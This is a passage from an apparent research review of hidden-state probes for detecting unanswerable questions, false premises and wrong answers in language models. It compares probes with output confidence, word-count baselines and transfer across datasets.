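A confidence threshold strict enough to block 85% of the unanswerable questions also blocks more than half of the correct answers. The answerability threshold blocks nearly all unanswerable questions but lets through nearly all wrong answers. At Gemma's accuracy of 28%, it would let through about 27 correct answers and 69 wrong ones for every 100 answerable questions. Requiring both scores to be above 0 blocks almost all unanswerable questions and keeps three quarters of the correct answers, but still lets through two fifths of the wrong ones.

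The answerability probe might ignore correctness because its training labels put correct and wrong answers in the same class. To test this, Wagner trained another version without any wrongly answered questions. On Gemma, this version gave the wrongly answered questions an average score 85% of the way from the unanswerable group's average to the correctly answered group's. For the other models, the figure was between 71% and 84%. The original labels were therefore not the cause. However, Yin and colleagues drew SelfAware's answerable and unanswerable questions from different sources, so a probe that had only learned to recognise the source would give the same result.

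### Word cues in SelfAware

To test how well wording alone predicts whether a question is answerable, Wagner trained a classifier on the words in each question, ignoring their order and using no language model. It distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.87. Most of the probes' performance on SelfAware can therefore be achieved without information about the model's internals.

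The remaining gap, from 0.87 to between 0.97 and 0.99, may also overstate what the probes add. Word counts miss synonyms and word order, while a hidden state is also a good representation of the text. A classifier using sentence vectors from a separate model, like the baseline of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, would be a stronger test.

Wagner also asked each model directly whether it could answer the question correctly, and the probability of "yes" was informative about answerability. Its AUROC was 0.88 for Gemma and 0.81 for Llama, but only 0.59 to 0.66 for the three Qwen models. The case against output signals therefore applies to ordinary confidence in an answer, not to everything a model can report.

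Some evidence suggests that the probes detect more than SelfAware's vocabulary. Wagner wrote factual questions about real and invented countries, using the same templates for both. Gemma's SelfAware probe separated the two sets with an AUROC of 0.76, even though questions about invented countries have little in common with SelfAware questions such as those about the meaning of life. A probe trained on the country questions scored 0.64 on SelfAware. Output confidence separated the country questions better than the SelfAware probe did, with an AUROC of 0.90, because the model was less confident when names were unfamiliar. Output confidence is least useful when a question looks ordinary and the model answers it confidently.

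Lavi and colleagues also tested their passage-based directions on SelfAware and, with new thresholds, got F1 scores between 71% and 79%. The directions could not have been fitted to SelfAware's word cues, although setting the new thresholds required labelled SelfAware questions.

### False premises in real questions

A fairer test needs answerable and unanswerable questions from the same source. *CREPE* (Yu, Min and colleagues, 2022) contains about 8,400 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and about a quarter of them rest on a false premise. One person asked how power plants store current, which power plants don't do. Another asked why an equal and opposite reaction doesn't cancel every action, which wrongly assumes that both forces act on the same object.

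Two annotators labelled each question by reading the comment with the most upvotes and judging whether it identified a false premise. A third decided when they disagreed. This takes much less work than researching every topic, but the labels depend on what one commenter chose to correct. Some premises are also debatable, which limits how well any method can score. For example, a person who asks how executives can sit on the boards of several large companies may or may not be assuming that directors work full time.

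Wagner used 500 questions with false premises and 500 without. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the five models.

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Output confidence, trained | 0.50–0.58 |
| P(True) for the model's answer | 0.54–0.58 |
| Word counts | 0.59 |
| Asking whether the model can answer correctly | 0.54–0.66 |
| Asking whether the premise is false | 0.43–0.67 |
| Probe trained on SelfAware | 0.65–0.70 |
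| Logistic regression probe | 0.69–0.73 |
| Difference-of-means direction | 0.74–0.78 |

Word counts were much less useful here than on SelfAware, and the probes' scores fell from nearly perfect separation to about 0.75. The drop suggests that much of the SelfAware result depended on how that dataset was built. But the hidden states still did better than every signal from the models' output.

Asking about the premise worked least well for Qwen2.5-3B, which labeled nearly every question as sound. Qwen2.5-7B gave an average probability of 0.93 that the premise was acceptable for questions with acceptable premises, and 0.84 for questions with false ones. A probe trained only on SelfAware did about as well as, or slightly better than, the best of these direct questions, so the two datasets appear to share some signal. Lavi and colleagues found weaker transfer from reading passages to CREPE, with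 F1 scores of 59% to 62% even after they chose new thresholds.

The difference-of-means direction did better than logistic regression in every model, probably because the regression overfitted its several hundred training questions. The results don't show exactly what the hidden states represent. The word-count baseline rules out a simple vocabulary cue, but questions with false premises may also tend to involve unfamiliar topics or unusual ideas, which a stronger text classifier could detect.

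### Using the probe to decide when to challenge a premise

Withholding an answer isn't very helpful to someone whose question contains a mistake, so Wagner tried to get Llama 3.1 8B to correct the mistake. The test used 120 questions with false premises and 120 sound ones, none from the probe's training data. Before running it, Wagner set the hypotheses and the conditions for abandoning them.

With an ordinary prompt, Llama never explicitly disputed a premise. When told to point out any false assumption instead of answering, it challenged 74% of the false premises but also 57% of the sound ones. For example, it wrongly objected that Neosporin is not an antibiotic. The instruction made the model object more often but did not make it much better at telling false premises from sound ones.

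Wagner then used the probe to choose the prompt for each question, instructing the model to challenge premises on the 35% of questions that the probe rated most doubtful and using an ordinary prompt for the rest.

| Policy | Llama 3.1 8B, false premises challenged | Llama 3.1 8B, sound premises challenged | Qwen2.5-7B, false premises challenged | Qwen2.5-7B, sound premises challenged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
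| Instruction for every question | 74% | 57% | 76% | 78% |
| Instruction for a random 35% | 26% | 20% | 27% | 27% |
| Instruction when the probe is doubtful | 42% | 14% | 41% | 16% |

The random policy gives the instruction as often as the probe does, so their results differ because of which questions the probe selects. Wagner says the probe roughly triples the precision of the challenges, but in this balanced test the share of Llama's challenges aimed at a false premise rose only from 56% to 75%.

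False premises are less common in practice, and about 250 of 1,000 questions from the forum would have one. Giving the instruction every time would produce about 185 justified challenges and 430 unjustified ones. Using the probe would produce about 105 of each and leave 145 false premises unchallenged. The probe is clearly more selective, but half of the people corrected would still have asked a sound question.

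A model can rightly challenge a false premise but give the wrong correction. Wagner used another model to compare Llama's corrections with those in CREPE, and they matched in 53% of Llama's explicit challenges to false premises. The true share could be higher because the check missed some paraphrases. If the same share applied when the probe chose the prompt, Llama would correctly explain the mistake in about 22% of questions with a false premise.

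### Two thresholds with certified limits

For systems that either answer or decline, Wagner proposes answering only when output confidence and the answerability score both exceed their thresholds. The aim is to give as many correct answers as possible within two limits that Wagner set: the system may answer at most 15% of unanswerable questions and let through at most 50% of wrong answers.

Low error rates on a small sample may be luck, so the procedure adds a statistical check. It trains the scores and chooses the thresholds on one part of the data, then counts the errors on a separate part. From each count it computes an upper limit for the true rate, with 95% confidence. If the system answers none of 41 unanswerable questions, the limit is the rate $p$ at which this would happen only 5% of the time:

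$$(1-p)^{41}=0.05,$$

which gives $p = 0.07$. If it answers three of the 41, the limit rises to 0.18 and the rule fails. A rule earns a certificate only if both limits are low enough, and the two limits hold together with at least 90% confidence. The guarantee applies to new questions only if they resemble the ones used for the check.

The table shows how many correct answers each rule delivered in a final test, and the column headings give the number available. A tick means the rule had a certificate. The learned combination merges the two scores into one number.

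| Rule | Gemma 2 2B (8) | Qwen2.5-3B (8) | Qwen2.5-7B (11) | Llama 3.1 8B (16) | Qwen2.5-14B (17) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 1 ✓ | 3 | 3 ✓ | 5 ✓ | 7 |
| Answerability only | 4 | 1 | 6 ✓ | 7 ✓ | 6 ✓ |
| Learned combination | 7 ✓ | 6 | 8 | 13 ✓ | 8 |
| Two thresholds | 5 | 6 | 11 | 12 ✓ | 8 ✓ |

The strongest evidence for using two thresholds comes from Llama, where the system delivered 12 of 16 correct answers (75%) with them and five with confidence alone. But each model gave only 8 to 17 correct answers, so a difference of one or two means little, including the learned combination's one-answer lead over the two thresholds on Llama. A drawback of the learned combination is that its single score doesn't show whether the system declined because the question seemed unanswerable or because the answer seemed wrong.

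The two-threshold rule was certified on two of the five models, and each single threshold was certified on three. At 14 billion parameters, the results show that both the two-threshold rule and the answerability threshold were certified, with eight and six correct answers delivered respectively, although Wagner writes that only the two-threshold rule was.

A 50% limit on wrong answers is also very loose. Llama answered 42% of the answerable questions correctly, so 100 such questions produce 42 correct answers and 58 wrong ones. Delivering 75% of the correct answers gives about 32, and the limit would allow 29 wrong answers alongside them. In the certification sample, only 3 of 18 wrong answers were delivered, a rate that would mean about 10 of the 58. The two-threshold rule was not certified at any stricter limit on wrong answers for any model, partly because each certification sample contained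 only 18 to 23 wrong answers.

Wagner repeated the whole procedure with 100 random divisions of the data for each of four models to see how much the results depended on the division. The two-threshold rule was certified in 68 of the 100 runs for Llama, but in only 18 to 32 for the other models. Its average coverage for Llama was 59%, which is probably a better estimate than the 75% from one division. When the rule was certified, the test error rate for unanswerable questions never exceeded the limit, and the rate for wrong answers exceeded it in at most 6% of those runs.

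On CREPE, where only the answerability score applies, four of the five models could meet a 15% limit on answering questions with false premises, but the certified systems answered only 9% to 25% of the sound questions.

### When "answerable" depends on the model

The two-threshold rule needs a generated answer to compute output confidence. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Chen, de Melo and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates the chance of a correct answer from the question alone. In this paper, a question is answerable if the model gets it right when always picking its most probable next token. A question with a definite answer is therefore "non-answerable" for a model that gets it wrong, which makes the paper's target closer to P(IK) than to answerability as used here.

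The method, Internal Confidence, needs no labelled examples. It prompts the model with the question of whether it can answer accurately, but generates no reply. At each layer and token, it passes the hidden state through the output step, as in the logit lens, and compares the scores for "Yes" and "No". It then averages the resulting probabilities, weighting each in proportion to $e^{-d^2}$, where $d$ is the distance from the last layer and last token. The last layer gets 72% of the weight and the one before it 27%, so earlier layers contribute almost nothing.

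Averaged over two sets of factual questions and one of mathematics problems, the method's AUROC was 0.60 for a 3.8-billion-parameter model, 0.64 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.67 for Qwen2.5-14B. Using only the last layer and token gave 0.61 for the Qwen model. On the mathematics problems, the method scored 0.668 and took 0.3 seconds per question. The probability of the whole answer scored 0.685 but took 25 seconds, although Chen and colleagues describe their method's score as the best in their comparison with methods that evaluate a finished answer. The method's advantage is speed, which is useful for deciding whether to look something up or pass the question to a larger model.

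Choosing the right remedy also requires knowing why the model is likely to fail. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty*, gave six models 650 questions that the models could not answer as posed, because documents were missing, the question was ambiguous or the model lacked the ability. The best model chose the right remedy 55% of the time, and GPT-4o 49%. Always blaming ambiguity would have been right 38% of the time. Llama 3 70B almost did that, recognising 97% of the ambiguous questions but only 2% of those beyond its ability.

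Even for questions about a passage, a fixed label of "answerable" or "unanswerable" can be misleading. A model may know the answer without the paragraph a researcher removed, or fail to find the answer when all the evidence is there. Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, therefore measure whether evidence is sufficient by how often a particular model answers correctly with it. For each problem, they vary which pieces of evidence the model sees and sample several answers. They then fine-tune the model so that its probability of answering, instead of seeking more information, matches its success rate.

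Ordinary calibration doesn't guarantee that confidence responds to the evidence. If a model succeeds 10% of the time with one paragraph and 90% of the time with another, a constant confidence of 50% is calibrated but doesn't help decide whether to keep searching. On MuSiQue, training raised the AUROC of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model's confidence from 0.738 to 0.830. It also reduced the Brier score from 0.182 to 0.092, while rescaling the original confidence reduced it only to 0.123. Li and colleagues read this confidence from output probabilities, but their success-rate labels could also be used to train a probe on hidden states, which could then learn how much a given passage helps a given model.

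## What a probe reads: correctness, recall or difficulty

On SelfAware, a classifier that saw only a question's words could match much of a probe's performance. It is similarly unclear what a probe detects when it predicts whether an answer is correct. It might detect that the answer is false, or it might detect that the question is hard or that the model knows little about the subject, both of which make errors more likely. The difference matters most when a model confidently recalls something false about a familiar subject, because a probe that relies on difficulty or unfamiliarity may miss the error.

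### Why a model need not represent correctness

If a country moved its capital tomorrow, a model trained today would still name the old one, with the same hidden states as before. Its answer would become wrong without any change that a probe could detect. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) makes the general point that correctness is a relation between an output and the world, and the model need not represent that relation. Refusal is different because it is something the model does. The last hidden state before the reply determines the first word, so if the model is about to begin "As of my knowledge cutoff", that state must contain information about that opening.

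This argument doesn't rule out useful probes. If most of what a model strongly recalls is true, a probe that measures the strength of recall will predict correctness fairly well. But it will fail on falsehoods that the model recalls as strongly as facts, and an average score can hide these failures if such falsehoods are rare in the test set.

### Errors that use the same recall as correct answers

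*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorted a model's errors by how much they depended on the subject of the question, then tested probes on each kind. It started from an earlier account of how models recall facts. In the early layers, the model adds attributes of the subject to the hidden states of the subject's name. In the middle layers, attention carries this information to the last token of the prompt. The upper layers then extract the requested attribute.

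A model can also produce an error this way. "Barack Obama" and "Chicago" occur together so often that a model may complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with Chicago instead of Honolulu. (The paper's example of a correct completion, that Obama studied in Chicago, is wrong, since he taught law there but studied elsewhere.) With an obscure name such as Brenda Johnston, the model has little to recall and may write "Portland" merely because it is a plausible city.

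The experiment used 12,293 prompts about people, asking for a father, mother, spouse or date of birth. For each wrong answer, the researchers blocked attention from the subject's tokens and measured how far the next-token probabilities moved, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$JS(p,q)=\tfrac12 KL(p\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12 KL(q\,\|\,m),\qquad m=\tfrac12(p+q).$$

Here $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities before and after blocking, and $KL$ is the KL divergence. If a model gives two names probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and blocking the subject makes them equal, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.10. If blocking only moves the probabilities from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.45 and 0.55, it is 0.001.

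Errors count as "associated" if their divergence is above the average for correct answers, because they then depend strongly on what the model has stored about the subject. The rest are "unassociated". Llama 3 8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones. The table gives the AUROC for separating each kind of error from correct answers.

| What the detector used (Llama 3 8B) | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
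|---|---|---|
| Hidden state of the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Hidden state of the subject | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Agreement among five samples | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

For Mistral 7B, the last-token probe scored 0.63 on associated errors and 0.92 on unassociated ones. Popularity, measured by monthly Wikipedia page views without any access to the model, detects unassociated errors nearly as well as the probe does, so much of the probe's success may come from detecting that the person is obscure.

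Some of the contrast follows from how Cheang and colleagues defined the groups. They classed errors as unassociated if they depended little on the subject. Correct answers usually do depend on it, so the two groups were bound to look different inside the model. As a further check, the researchers corrupted the subject's hidden states and found that this disturbed associated errors and correct answers in similar ways. But those states can affect the answer only through attention, so this check largely repeats the test used to sort the errors.

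The similarity between associated errors and correct answers is more informative, because both involve strong recall but differ in truth. At layer 25, the last-token states of correct answers had an average cosine similarity of about 0.2 with one another, as did those of associated errors. Unassociated errors had a similarity of about 0.5. The researchers explain that little information about the subject reaches the last token in unassociated errors, so the states mainly reflect the prompts' shared wording. A probe can learn to recognise that common pattern.

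The score of 0.69 is still above chance (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 0.72), so the hidden states contain some information about error beyond the strength of recall. This probe used only the last layer, and the score might be higher in another, since several earlier studies got better results from layers near the middle of the model.

Associated errors, which are harder to detect, made up 16% of Llama's errors overall, but they were more common for well-known people. Among the most popular subjects, 52% of answers were correct, 14% were associated errors and 34% were unassociated errors, so associated errors made up 29% of the errors. Among the least popular subjects, they made up about 1%. A probe tested on many obscure names can therefore look better than it would be for users who mostly ask about famous people.

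Training a model to refuse has the same problem. Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama to refuse questions that led to unassociated errors and to keep answering those it got right. It then refused 82% of new questions that led to unassociated errors, but only 28% of those that led to associated errors. It refused about the same share (29.5%) of the questions it got right. When they trained it to refuse questions that led to associated errors instead, it refused only 33% of new ones.

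### Comparing the probe with the wording of the question

Questions about events after a model's training data ends are a convenient source of wrong answers, but a probe can then succeed by noticing "2025" in the text. To separate lack of knowledge from such cues, Kazei built ConfabQA, a set of 784 questions that also includes obscure facts from before the cutoff. One asks who won the Academy Award for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony. (It was Rod Steiger.)

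Each probe used the hidden state at the end of the prompt. Kazei compared each probe with four classifiers that used only the question's words or simple features such as its length, in some cases along with its subject area and expected difficulty. The gain from hidden states is the probe's accuracy minus that of the best of these classifiers.

For Qwen3-1.7B, hidden states improved predictions of correctness on ConfabQA by only 2.4 percentage points, and by 3.0 on questions from before the cutoff. On the obscure questions, the probe did 2.5 points worse than the text baseline. All three differences are within the variation between test folds. These results fit the argument about correctness, especially since the same model's hidden states added 7.4 points in predicting whether it would refuse or give a wrong answer.

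Other models and questions gave very different results. The table shows the gains in percentage points.

| Model | Refusal or wrong answer, ConfabQA | Correctness, PopQA | Correctness, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 7.4 | 4.4 | 9.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | | 5.8 | |
| Gemma 2 2B | 16.3 | | |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.2 | 24.9 | 21.3 |

Hidden states added far more information about correctness in Llama than in either Qwen model, including the larger one, so size does not explain the difference. Llama refused 62.9% of the PopQA questions, and refusals count as incorrect, so the probe might have been predicting refusal. But when Kazei removed the refusals, gains of 20.8 and 17.7 points remained. The cause may be that Meta trained Llama 3 to refuse questions it had been answering confidently and wrongly. The published reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe no similar training. But the model families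 differ in many other ways, and nobody has varied only this training step.

A probe that greatly outperforms a text classifier uses more than the wording, but the extra information may still be about familiarity. A classifier trained on words cannot estimate how famous a name is if the name was missing from its training data, whereas some names appear thousands of times in the language model's training data. Cheang and colleagues' results show how many errors fame alone can reveal. Adding page views to Kazei's text classifiers would show how much of Llama's gain depends on familiarity.

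### Comparing the probe with a fitted output score

Entropy computed from the model's own output probabilities is a harder baseline to beat, provided it is fitted to the same training labels as the probe. *Confidence Without Cause* (Mishra, Sharma and Kumar, 2026) made this comparison on physics problems that contain an irrelevant detail. One problem gives an object's mass and speed, mentions the laboratory's floor area and asks for the kinetic energy. Qwen2.5-7B gave the right answer, 36 joules, for floor areas of 10, 20, 40 and 80 square metres, but the probability it assigned to that answer fell by a factor of 2.8 from the smallest area to the largest.

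The benchmark contains 155 such families of four prompts, and algebra software confirms that the detail cannot affect the answer. The target is sensitivity to that detail, not correctness. A family counts as sensitive if changing the detail lowers the log-probability of the right answer by at least 0.5, which divides its probability by about 1.65 or more. Qwen was sensitive on half of the 140 families tested.

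| Predictor of sensitivity (135 families) | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probe trained to predict correctness | 0.766 |
| Probe trained to predict sensitivity | 0.760 |
| Output entropy, fitted to the same labels | 0.727 |
| Words of the prompt | 0.651 |

The sensitivity probe beat entropy by 0.033, with a 95% confidence interval of −0.074 to 0.141, so the true difference could be a small disadvantage or a useful advantage. The same probe would have appeared to lead by 0.11 if compared with a baseline that used the words of the prompt. The comparison also slightly favours the probe, because the researchers report the best of 28 layers.

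The correctness probe's score suggests that sensitivity overlaps with difficulty, since the probe identified the sensitive families without sensitivity labels. But difficulty does not fully explain sensitivity, because the sensitivity probe's score still had an AUROC of 0.738 after Mishra and colleagues removed the part that the correctness probe could account for.

It may seem odd that a vector of 3,584 numbers does so little better than one entropy value. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, provide a useful framework for thinking about this. They list four places to look for uncertainty, in the order of the model's computation: the contributions of individual components, the hidden state they add up to, the token probabilities, and the meanings of the possible answers. Each follows from the one before by a fixed calculation, which can discard information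 but cannot add any. For any target $Y$, the mutual information $I$ therefore satisfies

$$I(Y;\text{hidden state})\ \ge\ I(Y;\text{token probabilities})\ \ge\ I(Y;\text{meanings}).$$

In one example, a small Qwen model's sampled answers to a mathematics question all give the same wrong result. The answers therefore vary little in meaning, but the hidden state lies close to a direction associated with uncertainty.

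A probe may do no better than entropy despite the inequality. With 135 labelled families, a probe may miss information that is present, whereas entropy is a single number computed from the output and needs little fitting. The inequality also compares a hidden state only with the probabilities computed from that same state. A layer-18 state at one token does not determine the final probabilities, because later layers also draw on other tokens. The ordering does not show how much information about truth any of the four contains. In the example of the relocated capital, the hidden state ranks first but contains no sign of the error.

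### Two answers to the same question

A probe that only detects hard questions gives every answer to a question the same score. It can still rank answers fairly well overall, as in the earlier example, where its AUROC was 0.74. But if we compare each correct answer only with wrong answers to the same question, every comparison is a tie and the AUROC drops to 0.50.

Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, used this comparison to separate the two explanations. The model, Ouro-RLTT, is "looped", meaning it runs its 48 layers four times on every token. It had to decide whether a statement was true, false or unknown given a few facts and rules. Kirin sampled four answers to each puzzle and gave the probe the hidden states for the prompt and the first 48 tokens of each answer, excluding answers that stated a conclusion within those 48 tokens. An earlier version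 of the test had stopped at the line marked "final answer". By then, 56% of the answers had already stated the correct conclusion, so the probe could have been checking that conclusion.

On the first set of puzzles, the probe had an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token confidence. Kirin then generated 1,164 harder puzzles and gave the baseline information about difficulty, including prompt length and the number of proof steps.

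| Predictor, second set | All answers, AUROC | Pairs from the same question, correct answer ranked higher |
|---|---|---|
| Token confidence and question features | 0.681 | 52% |
| Hidden states | 0.683 | 74% |
| Both | 0.734 | 69% |

Across all answers, the hidden states did no better than the baseline. Adding them to the baseline raised the AUROC by 0.053 (interval −0.006 to 0.109). They did much better at comparing answers to the same question, getting 74% of pairs right, but this estimate is uncertain because there were only 73 pairs (interval 64% to 83%). An ordinary AUROC hardly reflects this ability because it compares every wrong answer with every correct one. The test set's 59 wrong and 676 correct answers form about 40,000 such pairs, and only these 73 come from the same question.

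The result shows that the probe detected more than difficulty, but the extra information was also in the visible text. A classifier based on the words of the prompt and the same 48 tokens picked the correct answer in 75% of the pairs. Both methods seem to have detected answers that were about to reach a conclusion too soon. Kirin scored all 237 mixed pairs from the second set, and the wrong answer reached its conclusion first in 78% of them. The probe was right on 76% of those pairs and on only 52% of the others.

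The same test was inconclusive elsewhere. On GSM8K, the probe ranked the correct answer higher in 53% of pairs (interval 45% to 61%). For another version of Ouro on the logic puzzles, the figure was 57% (interval 46% to 67%). On trivia questions, the probe behind Probe-SD did somewhat better than chance on answers to the same question. In some settings, then, there is a signal that varies between answers to the same question, but it is weaker than scores across questions suggest.

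### Separate features for uncertainty and for error

Another way to test the objection is to look inside the hidden state for a component that marks errors and nothing else. Researchers do this with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. These directions are called features, and ideally each one corresponds to a single concept. For a hidden state $h$, the autoencoder computes

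$$z=\sigma\bigl(W_{\text{enc}}(h-b)+c\bigr),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b.$$

Each entry of $z$ is the strength of one feature. The matrices and the constants $b$ and $c$ are learned, and $\sigma$ here is a function that sets most entries to zero. Training makes the reconstruction $\hat h$ close to $h$ while keeping few features active.

Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, applied published autoencoders to Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. The Llama version turns the 4,096 numbers in a hidden state into 32,768 feature strengths. The models answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and the researchers measured the entropy of the models' probabilities over the four options. They labelled the quarter of answers with the lowest entropy "confident" and the quarter with the highest entropy "uncertain".

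A feature counted as an uncertainty feature if it was more active on uncertain correct answers than on confident correct ones. It counted as an incorrectness feature if it was more active on confident wrong answers than on confident correct ones. Some features passed both tests, and the paper calls these confounded. To find out what a feature did, Patel and colleagues set its strength to zero and let the model continue from

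$$h'=h+\hat h_{\text{suppressed}}-\hat h.$$

Adding only the difference between the two reconstructions preserves whatever the autoencoder failed to capture.

| Feature type (Llama 3.1 8B) | Number found | Effect of suppression on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty only | 700 | Fell, by up to 10.2 points for a single feature |
| Incorrectness only | 255 | Average change of −0.03 points |
| Both | 102 | Rose by 1.1 points when 55 selected features were suppressed together |

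This shows that the hidden states represent uncertainty and error partly differently, but it only weakly answers the objection. The features specific to confident errors predicted correctness barely better than chance, and suppressing them had almost no effect. The best predictor used three of the confounded features and had an AUROC of 0.787, slightly below the 0.805 for output entropy. If these three features were used to choose which questions to answer, the model could answer 53% of them at 81% accuracy instead of all of them at 62%. Since entropy ranks the answers at least as well, it would probably allow a similar trade-off without an autoencoder.

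The category of pure incorrectness features may also be unstable. When the researchers split the answers at the median entropy instead of comparing the top and bottom quarters, only 7.5% of these features in Llama kept their label, and most of the rest were relabeled as confounded. The researchers tested thousands of features without correcting for the number of tests, so some may have passed by chance.

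Suppressing the confounded features raised accuracy but also cut average entropy from 0.824 to 0.205. The model became much more confident but only slightly more accurate, and about 37% of its answers were still wrong. This change might make entropy less useful for flagging errors. In Gemma, the same procedure raised accuracy by only 0.2 points.

Kazei's search with a sparse autoencoder supports the same conclusion. In Qwen3-1.7B, one feature corresponds to the usual opening of a refusal. Adding it to the hidden state made a refusal opening the most likely first token in all 30 tested cases where the model had answered wrongly. Kazei found no comparable feature for wrong answers among the autoencoder's 32,768 features. Those most active on wrong answers related to topic, phrasing and answer format. The autoencoder captured only about half of the variation in the hidden states, so a marker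 of error could lie in the part it missed.

Changing the hidden states directly gave a similar contrast. Pushing them along a refusal direction almost always made the reply open with a refusal, although only about 30% of the replies ended as real refusals. Pushing them along the correctness direction had no consistent effect. Kazei's explanation is that a model can always begin a refusal, but it can give a correct answer only if it has the relevant fact.

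### Probes on one model, answers from another

Liu and colleagues had some success with probes that used the hidden states of a second model, which only processed the finished text. Those states could not record the first model's uncertainty while it was writing, so a probe can have some success without measuring that uncertainty. The states could record whether the answer seemed plausible to a reader, for example because a name fitted the place and period in the question.

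Kirin's work includes a test of how much a model's hidden states reveal about the quality of answers it reads. The candidate answers came from public datasets, and a probe had to pick the best answer in each group. Its choice was among the best 62.7% of the time with Ouro-RLTT and 54.4% with MiniCPM-2B, an ordinary model without loops. On a smaller subset of the data, random choice would succeed 28% of the time. Both models' hidden states therefore helped in judging answers the models hadn't written.

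A high AUROC on a model's own answers is therefore not enough to show that the probe detects the model's uncertainty. The model processes its own text as it generates it, so the probe may be using an estimate of plausibility that another model could also form from the same text. This could be useful, because an open model could help check a closed model's answers. But two models trained on similar text probably share many misconceptions, so the open model may fail to flag false answers that result from them.

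Some weaknesses are specific to one model. On the physics problems, Qwen was sensitive to the irrelevant detail in 70 families and Llama 3.1 8B in 32, and 25 families were in both sets. About 16 would overlap by chance if the sets were unrelated, so the models share some weaknesses but differ in many others. The text alone is not enough to predict which of the two models would be affected.

Researchers could measure private information directly by training one probe on the hidden states of the model that wrote the answers and another on those of a second model reading them, using the same correctness labels. If the writer's probe predicted correctness better, that would be evidence of information that the text does not reveal. The reader should know about as much as the writer, because a much stronger reader might recognise a wrong answer by knowing the right one.

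## Whether a probe works on tasks it was not trained on

A probe may predict errors on one dataset by learning which names are obscure or which questions are hard. On a different kind of task, those cues may be missing or may be associated with correct answers instead. Researchers check for this by training a probe on one dataset and scoring it on another. Most of these tests show a large drop in performance, but its size depends on how different the datasets are and on what the probe takes as input.

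### Reading a transfer grid

Ha and Vo (2025), in *Toward Better Generalisation in Uncertainty Estimators*, trained a probe on each of several datasets and tested it on the others. Each probe was a random forest whose input was the hidden state of the answer's last token at a middle layer. The table gives the AUROCs for Llama 2 7B on MMLU and two other multiple-choice datasets, RACE (reading comprehension) and SWAG (common sense).

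| Trained on | Tested on MMLU | Tested on RACE | Tested on SWAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| RACE | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| SWAG | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.78 |

Scores average 0.75 on the diagonal, where the training and test questions come from the same dataset, and 0.58 in the other six cells. The SWAG probe has the best score on its own dataset and the worst scores on the others, so anyone choosing among the three probes by their diagonal scores alone would pick the one that transfers least.

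A low calibration error can also hide the failure. The probe trained on SWAG has an error of 0.125 on SWAG but only 0.014 on RACE, where its scores hardly separate correct answers from wrong ones. Those scores probably cluster around the model's overall accuracy on RACE, which keeps the error low.

Transfer also varies with the language model. With Mistral 7B, the same procedure gave an average AUROC of 0.79 when the probe was trained and tested on the same dataset, and 0.68 when the datasets differed. For both models, training on two datasets and testing on the third raised the AUROC by at most 0.02 over the better of the two single-dataset probes.

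### Why different directions transfer poorly

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, looked for the cause of poor transfer in the probes' weights. They trained logistic regression probes on seven datasets covering general questions, biology and mathematics, using three models with up to 8 billion parameters. Probes for general factual questions worked fairly well on one another's datasets, but those for biology and mathematics did not transfer well.

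In the main experiments, on Qwen2.5-7B, most pairs of probes had directions with a cosine similarity below 0.5. The probes for TriviaQA and Natural Questions had a similarity above 0.7 and transferred well.

A simple model shows why the angle matters. Suppose that the hidden states for correct and wrong answers form two bell-shaped clouds with the same spread in every direction, and that their centres are $\delta$ standard deviations apart. A probe that points straight from one centre to the other sees the whole gap. A probe at an angle $\theta$ to that line sees only $\delta\cos\theta$, so

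$$\text{AUROC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta\cos\theta}{\sqrt2}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the best probe has an AUROC of 0.80, the others score as follows:

| Cosine with the best direction | 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.50 |

Real hidden states vary much more in some directions than in others, which weakens the link between cosine similarity and transfer. For example, if two numbers in every hidden state were always equal, a probe that used only the first would give the same scores as a probe that used only the second, even though the cosine similarity between the probes would be zero. In the data from Azizian and colleagues, the correlation between cosine similarity and transfer was 0.59, so similarity accounted for about 35% of the variation in transfer.

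The word "orthogonal" in the paper's title is also too strong. Two random directions in a space of this size are much closer to perpendicular, so two probes with a cosine of 0.4 have a lot in common. The researchers trained sparse probes, in which most weights are zero, and found that most pairs shared less than 15% of their non-zero weights. But when several inputs carry the same information, a sparse probe tends to keep one and drop the rest, so two probes can use different inputs to detect the same thing.

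Their experiments with mixed training data are better evidence. A probe trained on six datasets did substantially worse on the seventh than a probe trained on that dataset. The best weighted sum of the directions from the other six datasets' probes also did substantially worse, even though the researchers fitted the weights to labels from the seventh dataset. A single probe trained on all seven did only slightly worse than seven separate ones. One linear probe can therefore cover quite different tasks, but it seems to need labelled examples from each.

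### Recognising the task instead of the error

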